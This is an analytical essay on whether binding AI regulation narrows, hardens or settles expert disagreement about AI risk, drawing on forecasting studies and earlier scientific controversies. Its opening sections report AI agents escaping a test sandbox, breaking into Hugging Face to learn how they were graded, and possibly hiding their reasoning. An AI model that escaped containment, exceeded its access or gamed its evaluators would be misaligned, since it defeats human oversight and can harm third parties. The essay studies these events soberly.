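# How binding regulation affects expert disagreement about AI risks and benefits

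## The dispute over AI and the kinds of rule that might affect it

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much harm and how much good the technology will do. Some of the best-known researchers in the field think that AI could kill everyone. Others with the same training, including one who won the same prize, call that science fiction. Governments have begun to write rules for AI, some of which carry penalties. These rules might bring the experts closer together, drive them further apart, or let everyone else carry on while the experts keep arguing. No study has isolated the effect of regulation on what AI experts believe, so most of the evidence has to come from older disputes, such as those over new drugs, the ozone layer and nuclear power, and from the few years in which people have tested AI systems and passed laws about them.

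### The optimists and the pessimists

In this dispute, an optimist is an expert who expects the benefits of AI to outweigh risks that people can manage, and a pessimist is one who gives severe harm a substantial probability. The disagreement extends to three researchers who helped make the current technology possible. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio now warn of grave danger. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of AMI Labs, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

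Most of the pessimists work in universities, inside the AI companies, or both, according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, organised a public letter in 2023 asking developers to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The most prominent insider is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

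Among academics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest optimistic case. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The louder optimists are investors and executives, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, who ran the chip maker Nvidia until November 2026. These people have a financial stake in the dispute. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei does too, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for the industry to slow down.

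### What each side expects

Pessimists about AI risk gained a new argument in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped from a test onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a more capable swarm with the same faulty aims could do catastrophic damage, and feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei also worries that, because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, development could become too fast for anyone to understand the results. Many safety researchers add that the problem will get harder, because more capable agents may learn to hide their reasoning.

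LeCun blames the same break-in on bad engineering, telling Forlini that the agents did what OpenAI had asked of them, but in "sandboxes" (sealed test environments) that leaked. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported LeCun's more general argument from Seoul that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take charge. LeCun also argued that, with proper safety standards, AI development is safer than building jets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, are more guarded and accept that controlling ever more capable agents is an unsolved problem. But they want society to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. They are somewhat reassured that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents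 were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

People who are pessimistic about AI's risks can still be hopeful about its benefits. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and speed up economic growth, and he grants that refusing to build it would deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. Those who favor going slower argue that a delay of a year or two, if researchers used it well, would greatly reduce the risk, and progress would still feel fast. Yudkowsky's position leaves less room for this hope, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits if a sufficiently powerful AI wiped out humanity.

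The optimists disagree among themselves about how soon the benefits will come. Andreessen and the other "accelerationists" believe that technological progress is inevitable and fundamentally good for society, and Tan warns that safety rules would burden small companies that cannot absorb the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slower transformation. In slides for a talk with the same title as their essay, Narayanan wrote that it would happen "over decades" and recommended that governments help the technology spread into ordinary use. LeCun thinks that, outside mathematics and software, today's systems mostly replay knowledge people have already built up. The labels can therefore mislead, since Amodei, whom eNCA lists among the "doomers", expects far more from AI, and far sooner, than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

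Optimist and pessimist are therefore best read as two ends of a range. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) likewise describes a range of competing voices where others see two opposing sides. Amodei is hard to place at either end. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) warns of grave risks but also tells readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both a belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about it. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus is also hard to place. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) rejects the idea of extinction by 2030 but argues that AI is already doing real harm. Franzen is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress or kill others than of the AI itself.

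Views are not spread evenly across the range, though. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they struggle to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of explosive progress. They added that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another. If that is right, an expert's opinions are linked, and a single test result or law may not change one without affecting the others.

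### Promises, standards and laws

People in this debate use "regulation" for arrangements that have little in common. A binding rule is a requirement backed by law or treaty, and anyone who breaks it faces a penalty or loses a permission. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company that no authority can enforce as law. A technical standard is an agreed written method or specification that is binding only if a law or a contract makes it so. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. An evaluation regime determines who runs the test, who sees the results and what follows from them.

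To illustrate the differences, suppose a company called Larch has built a new model and wants to know whether its agents will stay inside the network that holds them. Testers put 200 copies of the model in a sealed network, give them a task they cannot finish there, leave one gap in the network's security, and count how many copies escape through it in 48 hours. The model fails if more than two escape. This test is an evaluation, and it measures what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

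Larch might begin by promising on its website to run the test before every release. The promise may be sincere, and breaking it would be embarrassing. But if a rival is about to launch, Larch can shorten the test to an afternoon, loosen the pass mark to ten escapes or withhold the result, and no official can stop the release.

Suppose a standards body publishes the method, specifying the number of copies, the size of the gap, the 48-hour period, and what counts as an escape. Two companies can then run the same test and compare their figures, and an outsider can tell whether Larch has followed the method in full. Larch still does not have to run the test. A hospital that buys the model could require it by contract, but Larch would then owe the test only to that hospital.

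Finally, a legislature forbids any company to release a model of this kind until an independent tester has run the published test and a regulator has seen a passing result. Larch loses its permission to sell if the model fails, and pays a fine if it skips the test. The law doesn't change the 200 copies or the gap in the wall, but it changes the regime and therefore what a doubter can reasonably say about the result. A pessimist has good reason to dismiss a pass that Larch awarded to itself, and an optimist has good reason to dismiss a frightening result that Larch published while raising money. Both objections are weaker when the tester is independent, although both sides can still complain that the test measures the wrong thing.

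Measures can move between these forms. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent. The commitment was voluntary, but Amodei also asked governments to require it of other companies, and in November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* listed it among five principles for a future law. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace.

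The leading companies made a broader promise at the White House on 29 September, when they signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal monitoring, external reviews and oversight by company boards. It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). If it does, much the same safeguards will become binding.

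### Three hypotheses

Two imaginary experts can illustrate how a binding rule might affect expert disagreement. The optimist puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next ten years at 1 percent, and the pessimist puts it at 20 percent. A law then makes the escape test compulsory, and two years of results come in.

One hypothesis is that binding rules narrow disagreement, meaning that they measurably reduce the distance between experts' beliefs. For example, after both experts study the same test results, the optimist moves from 1 percent to 3 and the pessimist from 20 to 10. A rival hypothesis is that binding rules harden disagreement, meaning that they increase the distance between beliefs or the experts' resistance to new evidence. In this case, the optimist decides that the law is meant to crush small companies and stops reading the results, while the pessimist takes every pass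 as proof that the test is too easy. A third hypothesis is that rules bring settlement, meaning that they end the dispute in practice without changing beliefs. The experts stay at 1 and 20 percent, but only models that pass the test can go on sale, so nobody has to win the larger argument before each release.

These are competing accounts of what rules mainly do, but a single law could have mixed effects. It might reduce experts' disagreement about whether a particular model escapes while increasing their disagreement about whether to trust the regulator.

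Telling the hypotheses apart is hard because experts also change their minds without any new law. After the incidents of summer 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. LeCun saw the same incidents and did not change his view. If a major AI law had taken effect that August, someone would probably have credited it with Kapoor and Narayanan's change of mind or blamed it for LeCun's refusal to change his.

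In the November essay, Amodei rejects the picture of AI risk as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. If so, an estimate of the risk is partly a forecast of the rules. Suppose a strict law passes and the pessimist's estimate falls from 20 percent to 10. The gap between the two experts has narrowed, but the pessimist may have learned nothing new about AI and simply expect the law to work. A good study would need separate questions about the technology and the safeguards.

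### Whether rules should wait for agreement

A common argument in AI policy holds that rules should wait until the experts agree, but its strength depends on which hypothesis is correct. Waiting has some merit because a legislature that acts on one faction's theory may make everyone bear the consequences if it is wrong, and laws are slow to repeal. However, the argument assumes that agreement comes before rules. If binding rules narrow disagreement by bringing out evidence that companies would otherwise keep to themselves or never produce, waiting delays one of the things that would create agreement. If rules harden disagreement, the case for waiting is stronger, provided that the experts are converging by some other route. If rules settle the practical question without changing beliefs, agreement was never necessary, and legislators can judge a proposed rule by the burdens it imposes and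 the harms it prevents.

Neither Amodei nor Kapoor and Narayanan would wait for everyone to agree before acting. Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody can yet be certain whether AI agents will give attackers the advantage in cybersecurity, but they still call for urgent action, including clear legal liability for what a company's agents do. In 2025 they objected to one type of rule, drastic interventions that presuppose a superintelligence nearly impossible to control, because they thought these would make things worse. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that current models are informative enough.

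The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024 and applies in every member state. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive AI law. The United States has no comparable federal statute, and Congress was still debating proposals in December 2026, although California has its own law for developers of the most advanced models.

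## What the experts disagree about and how far apart they are

A test result can bring two experts closer together only if they disagree about something the test measures. Much of the dispute over AI is about other things. Two people can accept every figure in a safety evaluation and still want opposite policies, because they care about different things or because each thinks the burden of proof is on the other. The effect a rule can have on a disagreement therefore depends on what kind of disagreement it is and how far apart the experts are.

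### Facts, causes, values, definitions and the burden of proof

The simplest disagreements are about facts. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups of forecasters in 2023 how likely it was that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median answer was 1 percent in one group and 25 percent in the other. A test can answer this question, and a rule can require companies to run the test and publish the result.

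People who agree on a fact can still have different causal models, or views of what causes what. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same 22 people how they would revise their estimates of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Economic statistics cannot resolve this disagreement, because both groups would accept the growth figure and still differ over what it implied. A rule might help indirectly, for instance by requiring companies to report how often their controls fail.

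Disagreements about values concern which risks people should accept and who should pay to reduce them. One participant in the 2023 study, who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, still argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity dies as to a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high. Somebody else might accept the 1 percent chance because AI could cure diseases, and no experiment will show which of them is right.

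*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees its collective answers between them. The experts were asked which sectors are most vulnerable to AI, a largely factual question, and for most risks they chose information, finance and national security. They were also asked who should bear responsibility for reducing the risks. That question is largely moral, and knowing exactly which sectors are vulnerable would not answer it. A law can assign responsibility, but that doesn't give people who disagree a reason to change their minds.

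Some disputes are about definitions. Panellists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release, because Anthropic had already released the models. Two people may therefore agree about every event even if one says that a government has now restricted a frontier model and the other says that none has restricted a release. A technical standard can remove this kind of confusion, as one did by defining what counted as an escape in the test of Larch's agents.

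The side with the burden of proof has to produce evidence, and loses the argument if it can't. Both groups in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humanity will go on living safely beside something more intelligent than itself. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued that doubters can simply point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will come. Another reader accepted this but did not think it excused the people predicting a break. This reader replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too.

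For practical purposes, a licensing law assigns the burden of proof. If a company must show that its model is safe before release, missing evidence counts against the company.

### The adversarial collaboration

A single number, such as a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, can obscure all of these disagreements. The most thorough attempt to break such estimates down grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments). They deliberated in four stages and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert ended up giving a 3 percent chance that AI would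 cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

One of the tournament's short-range questions now has an answer. The superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, and the experts were closer, but success on a mathematics contest is weak evidence about which group is right about extinction.

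Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the arguments for worrying about AI. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The organisers chose the skeptics for their low estimates of risk, not for their views on AI's benefits, so the group does not exactly match the optimists in the wider dispute.

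Participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued on a private forum, and met an opponent by video every two weeks to summarise each other's views. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change an expert's view on the main question. The participants then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these, and about an hour on each of four.

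Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the groups had not engaged with each other or did not understand each other's arguments. The evidence is moderately against this, because each side could summarise most of the other's case and the disagreement remained. However, a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' list of the concerned group's best arguments left out the one the concerned group had listed first, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

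The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030, but no single event on the list would have closed more than about 5 percent of the gap between them.

Different expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and slow adoption. Many of them also thought society would react to early signs of danger.

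The last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. This explanation is the least secure of the four, because Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of the difference throughout the discussions but did not measure it, and they do not know whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI.

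*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* two and a half years after the experiment.

### What would change their minds

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues needed to measure how much a person expects to learn from an answer. Call the crux C and the ultimate question, whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, U. The value of information is

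VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U|C) ‖ P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U|not C) ‖ P(U)]

where P(U|C) is the forecaster's estimate of U if C happens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new belief p lies from an old belief q:

KL[p ‖ q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the report's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the chance of the crux at 35 percent. If the crux happens, she would move to 28 percent, which implies that she would move to 15.7 percent if it does not. The two divergences, calculated with base-10 logarithms, are about 0.0080 and 0.0027. Weighting them by 35 and 65 percent gives a VOI of 0.0045. Learning with certainty whether the catastrophe would happen has a VOI of 0.217, so the crux's VOI is about 2 percent of that. This is a typical score for one of the concerned group's better questions.

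The value of discrimination is the corresponding measure for two people who disagree:

VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)]

D is the distance between the two people's estimates of U, measured as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The weight w is a joint estimate of the chance of C, found by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive VOD means they expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative one means they expect to disagree more.

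The question about METR and self-copying AI was the best crux for narrowing the gap, ranking as the strongest for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a skeptic called Blake, at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9 percent. If METR finds the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake's would barely move, widening the gap. If it does not, Yael's would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink. The pair's joint estimate of the chance that METR finds them is about 22 percent, so the reassuring result gets most of the weight and the expected gap shrinks by 5.35 percent.

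Even the best crux would narrow the dispute mainly by reassuring the concerned participants if nothing alarming turned up. A positive finding would move the median skeptic from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, but the skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Some concerned participants would worry more after a positive finding because powerful AI would be nearer, while others would worry less because evaluators would have caught the danger in time or because governments might then respond.

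For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 percent to 6 percent, and the median skeptic's would not change. This was the question most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. A regulator who relied on a panel drawn from one camp could expect the other camp to be similarly unmoved.

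Several candidate cruxes were themselves rules. The table gives each group's median forecast for these, and for the METR question as a comparison. The last column gives the expected change in disagreement for the median pair.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk if yes / if no | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
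| US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.03% wider |
| At least 4 of 12 proposed US AI policies in force (ten-minute forecast) | 65% / 15% | 20% / 22.9% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 7.1% wider |
| At least 5 of the same 12 in force (one-hour forecast) | 36% / 50% | 18% / 27.8% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 0.05% narrower |
| International AI safety body including the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.10% / 0.12% | 0.9% wider |
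| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 1.5% wider |
| METR or similar group finds self-copying AI that evades shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 5.4% narrower |

Learning whether a US testing law had passed would not change the median member's estimate of catastrophe in either group. In the ten-minute forecasts, the package of policies appeared likely to widen the disagreement. Every concerned participant would worry less if it passed, and most of them expected it to pass. The skeptics thought it would probably fail, and most would not change their estimates either way. A joint estimate therefore gives failure more weight than the concerned group did, and failure would raise the concerned group's estimates, moving them further from the skeptics'. When the groups had an hour to think and a slightly different question,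 the skeptics thought the package more likely to pass than the concerned group did, and the effect disappeared.

These figures are too uncertain to show that regulation hardens opinion. They come from eleven people on each side, and nobody knows how well people forecast their own changes of mind. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that most participants seemed to treat each event as evidence about what the world would be like in 2030. A strict law might lower the risk, but its passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough for legislators to act. An estimate that reflects both possibilities cannot isolate the effect of the law.

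Policies hardly mattered in the concerned group's earlier forecasts, but three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the study gave the response of policymakers and the public as their reason. Rosenberg and colleagues call this inconsistent. One participant went from 60 percent to 30, another from 25 to 20, and the third from 21 to 18 after deciding that the EU and the United States would probably adopt some regulation that meaningfully reduced risk. One skeptic also lowered their estimate, partly because regulation seemed likely to slow the technology. Participants' own explanations are weak evidence of cause, but they are the closest thing to direct evidence that the prospect of regulation changes what experts believe.

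### How the measure changes the answer

Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25 percent to 20 and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12. The size of this narrowing depends on how one measures distance. In percentage points, a move from 20 to 21 percent is the same size as a move from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, although the second makes the catastrophe eleven times as probable. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), allow a fairer comparison of small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues' D is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, using base-10 logarithms.

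| Distance between the medians | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |
| D | 0.63 | 0.46 | 27% |

The concerned group accounts for almost all of the narrowing in percentage points, but in log-odds the skeptics' increase from 0.10 to 0.12 percent accounts for nearly two-fifths of it. The mean estimate fell in both groups, from 28.4 to 23.8 percent among the concerned and from 0.54 to 0.46 percent among the skeptics. The gap between the means shrank by 16 percent when measured in percentage points and by about 2 percent in log-odds.

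The 5 percent figure for the best crux also depends on the measure. Rosenberg and colleagues express it as a drop in the pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, but it is a drop in D. The weighted average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7 percentage points, a fall of 4.6 percent. In log-odds, the gap falls by only 1.7 percent.

Percentage points suit decisions about how much to spend on safety, since expected harm is proportional to probability, but log-odds better show whether people have come to agree. If the optimist at 1 percent and the pessimist at 20 percent both read a test result as halving the odds of catastrophe, they move to about 0.5 and 11 percent. The gap falls from 19 percentage points to less than 11, but it stays the same in log-odds because both changed their odds by the same factor. A rule that produces good news can therefore seem to create agreement when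 everyone is less worried but their original difference remains.

The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human wellbeing. The median forecasts for such an outcome by 2100 were 35 percent in the concerned group and 7.6 percent among the skeptics. That gap is larger in percentage points than the gap over existential catastrophe, but only about a third as large in log-odds. Over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 and 30 percent. The two groups nearly agree on that question, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about when things will go wrong and whether anyone will survive.

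Forecasts can also depend on how a question is worded and how long people think about it. A comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the results of the 2022 tournament, reports that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe, assuming AI had already caused two large and escalating disasters, was 37 percent after ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after an hour's. An apparent change in expert opinion after a new law therefore means little unless the same people have answered the same question in the same way.

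### The larger panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, comes closer to that standard. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

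In LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow that large, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

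The panellists also disagreed about whether governments would act. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI release by 2030. Panellists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought such voluntary restraint would replace government action.

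The tenth survey, conducted in June and July 2026, covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. With rapid progress, rich countries' economies would grow 5 percent a year in 2050, compared with a recent trend of about 2 percent. Experts expected almost no increase in life satisfaction at any speed of progress.

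The scenario in which AI saves the most lives is therefore also the one with the most catastrophic risk. An expert who expects rapid progress has reason to be both more hopeful and more fearful than a colleague who doesn't, which is why Amodei is hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist. Evidence about the speed of AI progress could lead two experts to agree on both the benefits and the risks, but they could still disagree about whether the benefits are worth the risks.

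### Why it is hard to credit or blame a rule

LEAP also shows how much opinion can move in nine months. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. On the scale they used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

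The scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether its effects will be good, so the groups may disagree about risk as much as before. The averages also don't show how much individuals changed their minds. About a quarter of the participants moved their forecasts by more than a full point, 15 percent upwards and 11 percent downwards. Still, superforecasters no longer consistently expect slower progress than the experts do. In the later survey, their median date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

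The EU's AI Act, which began to impose duties on makers of general-purpose models in August 2025, may have helped to halve that distance, but the technology also changed over the same months. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that an AI could complete with 80 percent reliability, by METR's measure, was one that takes a skilled person an hour and a half. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of more than three hours. Events can also settle a question that the panel was asked to forecast. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

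The adversarial collaboration had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It took place just after the release of GPT-4, when politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. If the three concerned participants who cited this attention had kept their original estimates, the group's median would have stayed at 25 percent and the headline narrowing would have nearly disappeared. A reader who knew only the medians might attribute the change to eight weeks of argument, when the participants attributed it to this attention.

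The timing of laws makes their effect on expert disagreement even harder to judge. Legislatures tend to act when disagreement is unusually high, often after an alarming event, and unusually high disagreement is likely to fall on its own. Suppose the gap between two groups of experts varies between 15 and 25 percentage points with no long-term trend, and legislators pass a law when it reaches 25. A year later the gap will probably be smaller, whatever the law contains, and the law's supporters will say that it worked. If an accident both frightens the pessimists and prompts the law, people may instead blame the law for the split.

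Experts can also react to a law before it exists. The participant who moved from 21 percent to 18 did so in the spring of 2023 because they expected European and American rules. The EU's law came into force the following year, so a researcher who compared opinions just before and just after that date would have missed this change.

A convincing study would therefore need to ask separately about the technology and the safeguards, and to survey the same people repeatedly, starting well before a rule takes effect. It would also need a comparison, such as a risk the rule does not cover. If expert disagreement narrowed for the regulated risk but not for the other, the rule would be a plausible cause. LEAP already has the panel and regular surveys to attempt this.

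## Settling a dispute without agreement

The two groups in the 2023 study were still far apart after eight weeks of argument, but a dispute can end in practice without agreement. Scholars of scientific controversies have described several ways this happens.

### Resolution, closure and abandonment

In *Scientific Controversies* (1987), Engelhardt and Caplan brought together scholars from the sciences and humanities to examine how disputes over applied science end. Their four main cases were nuclear power, workplace safety standards, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, and Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure. In all four, people argued about ethics, money and politics as well as facts.

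In one chapter, the philosopher Ernan McMullin counts a disagreement as a controversy only if it is public and continuing. *Controversies in science*, a study of English science teachers, later adopted this definition. McMullin distinguishes three ways a controversy can end. Resolution means that the participants come to agree because of argument and evidence they accept. Closure means that something other than the merits ends the dispute, such as a court ruling, a vote or a refusal to fund more research. Abandonment means that the participants lose interest, retire or die before anyone answers or decides the question.

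Tom Beauchamp's chapter in the same volume, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, uses "closure" more broadly, to mean any end to a controversy, whether or not the truth is found. McMullin's narrower sense is more useful for AI, because a licensing law could end a dispute over a model's release without giving either side a reason to change its mind.

An observer could tell whether a dispute was resolved or settled without agreement by asking the same people the same question before and after it ended. In a resolution, their answers move closer together, and those who were wrong can name the evidence that changed their minds. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, but magnetic patterns in the sea floor convinced most of them in the 1960s.

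When a dispute ends by closure, people change their conduct but not their answers to the disputed question, and the losers usually complain about the procedure. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012) describes a clear case. In a working group of the International Astronomical Union, seven members wanted to keep Pluto as a planet, seven did not, and seven wanted a compromise. In August 2006 the union's conference adopted a definition that excluded Pluto, and Pluto came off the official list. More than 300 people signed a petition refusing to use the definition, and a conference two years later also failed to reach consensus.

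When experts abandon a dispute, they publish fewer papers on it without reaching a verdict, and those who still care give the same answers as before. For decades chemists argued over the structure of the 2-norbornyl cation, a short-lived charged molecule that served as a test case for an unfamiliar kind of bonding. Once other work had established that such bonding was real, most of them stopped caring about the test case. Herbert Brown, a Nobel laureate, never accepted the majority's account of it. A crystal structure confirmed that account in 2013, after Brown had died.

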